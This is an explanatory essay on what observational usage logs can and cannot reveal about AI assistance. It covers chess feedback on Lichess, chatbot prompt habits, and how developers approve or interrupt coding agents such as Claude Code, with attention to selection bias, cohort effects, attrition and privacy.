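Most employers that log how people use an assistant have never withheld it at random or planted errors in its advice. The people in their logs chose when to ask for help, how closely to check it and whether to keep using the assistant. These logs can cover thousands of people for years, which few experiments can do. But if frequent users perform better than occasional ones, we can't assume the assistant is the reason, because motivated people may both use it more and improve faster.

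### Chess players who asked for feedback

Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, looked for evidence of learning in the records of Lichess, a free chess website. After a game, a player can ask Stockfish, a program that plays far better than any human, to analyse it. Stockfish shows how much each move helped or hurt and which move would have been best. The player then plays the next game without Stockfish, so the records contain both the request for help and the unassisted performance that follows.

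Lichess shows whether anyone has analysed a game but not who did, so in a game between two people it could have been either player. Riedl and Bogert therefore used rated games against bots, chess programs that people play mainly for practice, because the human player almost certainly asked for the analysis. The newest version of the study covers 403,010 of these games by 52,251 people, up to each person's 50th game. The researchers ran all 70 million moves through one version of Stockfish and scored the player's accuracy in each game out of 100.

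Players requested feedback on about 21 percent of the games they won or drew and 11 percent of those they lost. They lost 57 percent of their games, so only about two in five of the games with feedback requests were losses. A count of requests alone would not distinguish players who study their mistakes from those who replay their wins.

Riedl and Bogert suggest that people avoid feedback that threatens their self-image, and that free, private analysis makes it easy to enjoy a win again. Stronger players were more willing than weaker ones to analyze their losses. But the records contain no direct evidence of motives, and some players may have skipped analyzing a loss because they already knew what they had done wrong.

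### Did the feedback improve their play?

Riedl and Bogert first compared each player's games with one another, which removes constant differences between players, such as talent. The total number of games a player had analysed made no difference to later accuracy. But each analysed defeat was associated with a later gain of 0.05 points in accuracy, and each analysed win with a loss of 0.05. These changes are small, since ten analysed defeats would correspond to a gain of half a point, while the standard deviation of accuracy across games is 6.5 points.

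This comparison can't remove differences that change over time. A player who decides in March to take chess seriously may start analysing defeats and also start reading chess books. To deal with this, the researchers used a two-step method called a control function:

1. They predicted whether a player would request feedback, using two influences that should affect improvement only through the request. These were whether the player had ever used the feature before, and how many games other people analysed that day, which would fall if the site had technical problems.
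2. They took the part of each request that these influences did not predict, treated it as a sign of motivation, and adjusted for it when they estimated the effect of feedback on accuracy.

After this correction, the effect of analysing games rounded to zero for wins, for defeats and for all games together. Riedl and Bogert conclude that motivated players would have improved just as much without the feedback.

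That conclusion depends on assumptions that may not hold. In the data, players become "aware" of the feature when they first use it, and a burst of motivation may have led them to try it. The correction also seems to adjust for whether the player unexpectedly lost the same game in which accuracy is measured. The coefficient on that adjustment is −5.17 points, close to the raw gap of about 5 points between lost games and the rest. If feedback made players more accurate, they would lose less often than expected, and adjusting for losses would remove some of the improvement.

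The main estimates also cover only 8,304 of the 52,251 players, partly because the method can't use players who analysed all of their games or none. These records provide no convincing evidence that feedback helped the average player, but they don't show that it was useless.

### Did it widen the skill gap?

Separately, Riedl and Bogert estimated that each analysed game was associated with a gain of 0.037 accuracy points for the stronger half of players and 0.021 for the weaker half. They conclude that access to AI feedback widens the skill gap. This is the opposite of expertise reversal, in which weaker players would gain more.

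The researchers acknowledge that they did not correct these estimates for self-selection. If their corrected result is right and feedback itself has no effect, the stronger players would have pulled ahead anyway. The difference is also tiny, at 0.016 points per analysed game on a 100-point scale. The average player analysed 1.2 games, which makes a gap of about 0.02 points. For someone who analysed 49 games, the gap would be only 0.8 points.

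### Why chess is easier to study than office work

Firm conclusions are hard to draw even from the Lichess data, and most other logs are much less informative. Every rated Lichess game is an unaided test unless a player secretly uses a chess program. Stockfish provides the ground truth for every move within seconds, and each opponent has a rating, so the researchers can adjust for difficulty. The insurer's log, by contrast, contains few unaided decisions, often lacks ground truth, and has no difficulty ratings for its claims.

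The Lichess study also can't measure what happens to people who let an assistant do the work, which is a central problem in skill atrophy. Lichess players receive feedback only after a game, so the feedback doesn't replace their own practice as the on-demand button did in the chess-training experiment.

### Habits in chatbot conversations

Chatbot logs usually contain neither unaided tests nor ground truth. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 conversations that 7,955 users had with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated what users asked for, such as a Python program, from how they worded it, such as whether they said "please". They converted the wording of each conversation's opening message into a list of numbers and measured how far it was from the wording of the user's earlier opening messages.

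Users kept making new kinds of request, but within about five conversations they settled on two to four ways of wording them. Early wording also tended to persist. People who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29 percent of later ones, compared with 2.5 percent for everyone else. Across 13 words and phrases, people who used one early later used it roughly 6 to 49 times as often as those who hadn't.

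Another explanation is that polite users were already polite before they used the chatbot. Zhu and colleagues tried to allow for this by giving each user a baseline tendency in their statistical model. But whether a word appeared in someone's first five conversations is also fixed for each person, so this adjustment can't separate a habit formed with the chatbot from a lifelong one. The researchers say their data do not support causal conclusions. A chatbot company could test whether the habit forms through chatbot use by showing new users different example prompts at random.

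Users' wording habits seemed to weaken when they changed models. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their new messages differed more in wording from their recent ones than those recent messages had differed from one another. Longer gaps between the later messages, or people saving new kinds of work for GPT-4, may explain some of the difference.

These findings don't show whether the habits were good or bad. The log contains no measure of success, so it can't be used to estimate the habituation effect, which is a difference in outcomes. A user who types the same opening every time may still check each answer carefully.

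### Coding agents and their supervisors

Approvals and interruptions reveal more about how people supervise AI. A coding agent writes and changes software for its user and can run commands on the user's computer. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users could let it proceed without asking, and they could interrupt it at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different amounts of experience:

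| Behaviour | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| approved all actions automatically | about 20% of sessions (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% of sessions (by 750 sessions) |
| interrupted the agent | 5% of turns (users with around 10 sessions) | about 9% of turns |

A turn is the work the agent does after a message from the user. The two trends are consistent, because someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while someone who approves everything in advance has to interrupt the agent. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change in how people supervise the agent. It also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the original settings pushed newcomers towards approving each action.

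Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Users made another 17 percent of interruptions because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because they had received enough help to continue alone.

Counting interruptions also misses most of the supervision. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The developers interrupted Claude Code in 4.5 percent of turns, and this rate stayed stable over the months of the study. But in about 46 percent of turns they objected after the agent had finished, for instance by correcting it or reporting a failure.

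### Four explanations for rising approval

More than one of these explanations for the rise in automatic approval could be true at once:

| Explanation | What has changed | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| automation bias | users overlook visible signs that an action is harmful | users let more harmful actions through as they gain experience, although the signs are just as clear |
| justified trust | users check less where mistakes are rare or easy to undo | users still check risky actions, and little harm results |
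| better models | the agent proposes fewer bad actions | approval rises among new and experienced users alike when a new model arrives |
| a new way of supervising | users check at a later stage | users catch as many mistakes as before, but by interrupting or by inspecting the finished work |

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether a user refuses dangerous actions. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed actions are dangerous. One user refuses all 10 and 20 harmless actions, while another approves all 10 and refuses 30 harmless actions. Both users approve 97 percent of the actions.

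That was the actual approval rate for individual permission requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented. They may have been concentrating on the decisions that mattered most, or they may have stopped reading the routine requests.

Anthropic had a research company test whether 1,053 paid testers would notice a dangerous request. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

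The danger was visible in the command itself, so this result is stronger evidence of automation bias than of justified trust. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who had already answered 50 requests may also have been faster and less careful to begin with. A long session is different from months of experience, so the test doesn't show that experienced users are worse than new ones at catching dangerous commands.

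Some evidence supports the other explanations too. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. We would expect both changes if the model had improved, though the staff may also have become better at using the agent.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers. Those who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand. This may be because demanding supervision leads people to approve code without understanding it, or because code that is hard to understand is more demanding to supervise.

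### Comparing users with themselves

An average can rise even if no individual changes. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 tire of the approval requests and quit, 20 of the remaining 50 users approve automatically. The rate of automatic approval rises from 20 to 40 percent without anyone becoming more trusting.

Those percentages match Anthropic's, but the example is invented, and the published figures don't show how much of the real increase arose this way. The analysis covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day, so the most experienced group consists of unusually heavy users.

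Following the same people from their first session to their latest would remove this problem. If the 50 people who stayed had the same approval rate at the start as at the end, the apparent trend would disappear.

Following a comparison group over the same period helps too. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 400 developers who used AI with 400 who did not, using two years of logs from the programming software company JetBrains. The AI users wrote substantially more code but also deleted significantly more. In a separate survey, 62 developers reported being more productive but saw little change in other parts of their work.

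The developers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been working on different projects. The extra deletions could mean that developers were carefully removing the AI's mistakes, or that they had accepted poor code and had to redo it later.

### Comparing people who joined at different dates

Users gain experience while the software around them changes. To separate the two, an analyst can compare people who joined at different times. Suppose the insurer records how often its handlers accept the assistant's advice without opening the claim file:

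| Handlers who started in | Rate in January | Rate in April | Rate in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| April | – | 30% | 40% |
| July | – | – | 40% |

In July, the newcomers skip the file just as often as people with six months' experience, so the increase in the first row more likely comes from something that changed for everyone, such as a better model or simpler claims. If the insurer looked only at the first row, it would miss this comparison and conclude that handlers become less careful with experience.

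Even this comparison isn't conclusive. The table would look the same if every three months of experience raised the rate by 10 points and each new group arrived 10 points more willing to skip the file than the last. The July recruits might have picked up the habit from using chatbots at home. More data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because the date always equals the joining date plus the time since joining. The analyst needs outside knowledge, such as a test showing that each group was equally careful when it started.

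### Holding the model and the task fixed

An analyst can also compare new and experienced users of the same model version in the same week, so that a better model can't explain any difference between them. Keeping to one version works less well for following people over time, because a version may be in use for only a few months, which may be too short for a skill to fade. Users may also choose the version themselves, as the people who moved to GPT-4 did.

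The analyst also has to watch for changes in the product around the model. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began to replace permission requests with an automated check as the default in Claude Code for many users. Working without permission requests had usually been a choice, but after the change it could mean only that the user had kept the default settings, so approval rates from before and after that date are not comparable.

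A change in the mix of tasks can also look like a change in how people supervise. On Anthropic's service for software developers, 87 percent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on complex ones. If a company's work shifted from 80 percent simple tasks to 20 percent, human involvement would fall from 83 to 71 percent even if people supervised each kind of task as before.

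Such shifts are common. In a March report on its Claude chatbot, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used it longer attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to get successful responses. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent in seven months.

That second report adjusted for the mix by comparing sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month. In these comparisons, 15 percent of sessions by novices ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. But an AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user whose session went badly may have looked less expert, which would exaggerate the difference.

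Adjusting for the task can also remove part of the effect an employer wants to measure. If people give an agent harder work because they trust it, a comparison limited to equally difficult tasks would leave out that effect of trust.

### Linking logs to outside tests

These adjustments can't supply an outcome missing from the log, so the analyst has to get it from another source. Baumann and colleagues linked each session to the code that the developer kept. Developers kept 65 percent of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote more than 99 percent of the code, compared with 56 percent in sessions where developers and the agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher figure could mean that the agent's code was better or that the developers checked it less.

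They also ran a security scanner on the code. It found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines where the agent wrote nearly everything, 0.15 where the developer and the agent shared the work, and 0.12 where the developer wrote it all. These rates make it less likely that developers kept more of the agent's code because it was better. But the projects may have differed, and a scanner can miss flaws or flag harmless code.

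A scanner assesses code, so it doesn't measure the skill of the person who accepted it. To look for atrophy, the insurer could twice a year ask a random sample of handlers to decide a set of closed claims without the assistant, and link their scores to its log. It should select the handlers itself rather than take volunteers, because those who were confident of their skills would be more likely to volunteer. A steeper fall in scores among the heaviest users would be evidence of atrophy but not proof, because handlers choose how heavily to use the assistant.

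### People who quit and work outside the log

When we follow the same people over time, we learn only about those who stay. In the chess study, the average player contributed fewer than eight games, and only 5 percent contributed more than 50. Zhu and colleagues excluded anyone with three or fewer conversations because they were studying how habits form.

People may stop using an assistant for reasons related to the outcome being measured. If users who catch its mistakes quit, those who remain will look more trusting and possibly less skilled. In Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. A log of long-term users would therefore include few of the novices for whom the tool didn't work.

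An analyst can at least estimate how much the missing sessions might matter. Sessions in the data collected by Baumann and colleagues had an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. The researchers calculated that the average would be 65.9 if people had abandoned 10 percent of all sessions, those sessions were missing from the data, and each counted as zero. With 30 percent missing, it would be 51.2.

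Logs also miss what people do elsewhere. A developer who seems to approve everything may read the code carefully in another program before using it. In its June 2026 economic report, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had been unable to see Claude's impact outside user sessions, and it presented the first results of a survey it had launched in April.

This gap matters especially for skill atrophy. A handler who uses the assistant for every claim at work but teaches an evening class on insurance law is still getting practice that the log doesn't record. If a handler uses a chatbot privately, assisted decisions are logged as unassisted practice.

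### Privacy and long-term records

To detect a gradual loss of skill, an analyst has to follow the same person over months or years and link their AI use to test results. Privacy rules tend to restrict such records. Zhu and colleagues identified users by a scrambled form of their IP address. A user whose address changed would appear to quit and return as a newcomer, and several people sharing an address could appear as one user.

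Companies that hold better records seldom let outsiders read them. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups each studied roughly 250,000 conversations through a privacy tool. The groups wrote questions, an AI model answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Because nobody could read the conversations, classification errors were hard to catch. The groups first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some that worked well there produced misleading categories for conversations with Claude.

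Group percentages also can't show who changed. If 30 percent of conversations involve careful checking in both January and June, everyone may have behaved consistently, or half the users may have become careless while the others improved. An employer could calculate each person's change privately, using codes instead of names, and publish only the averages. It would have to leave out very small groups to protect their members, and the most experienced specialists, who have the most skill to lose, are often in such groups.
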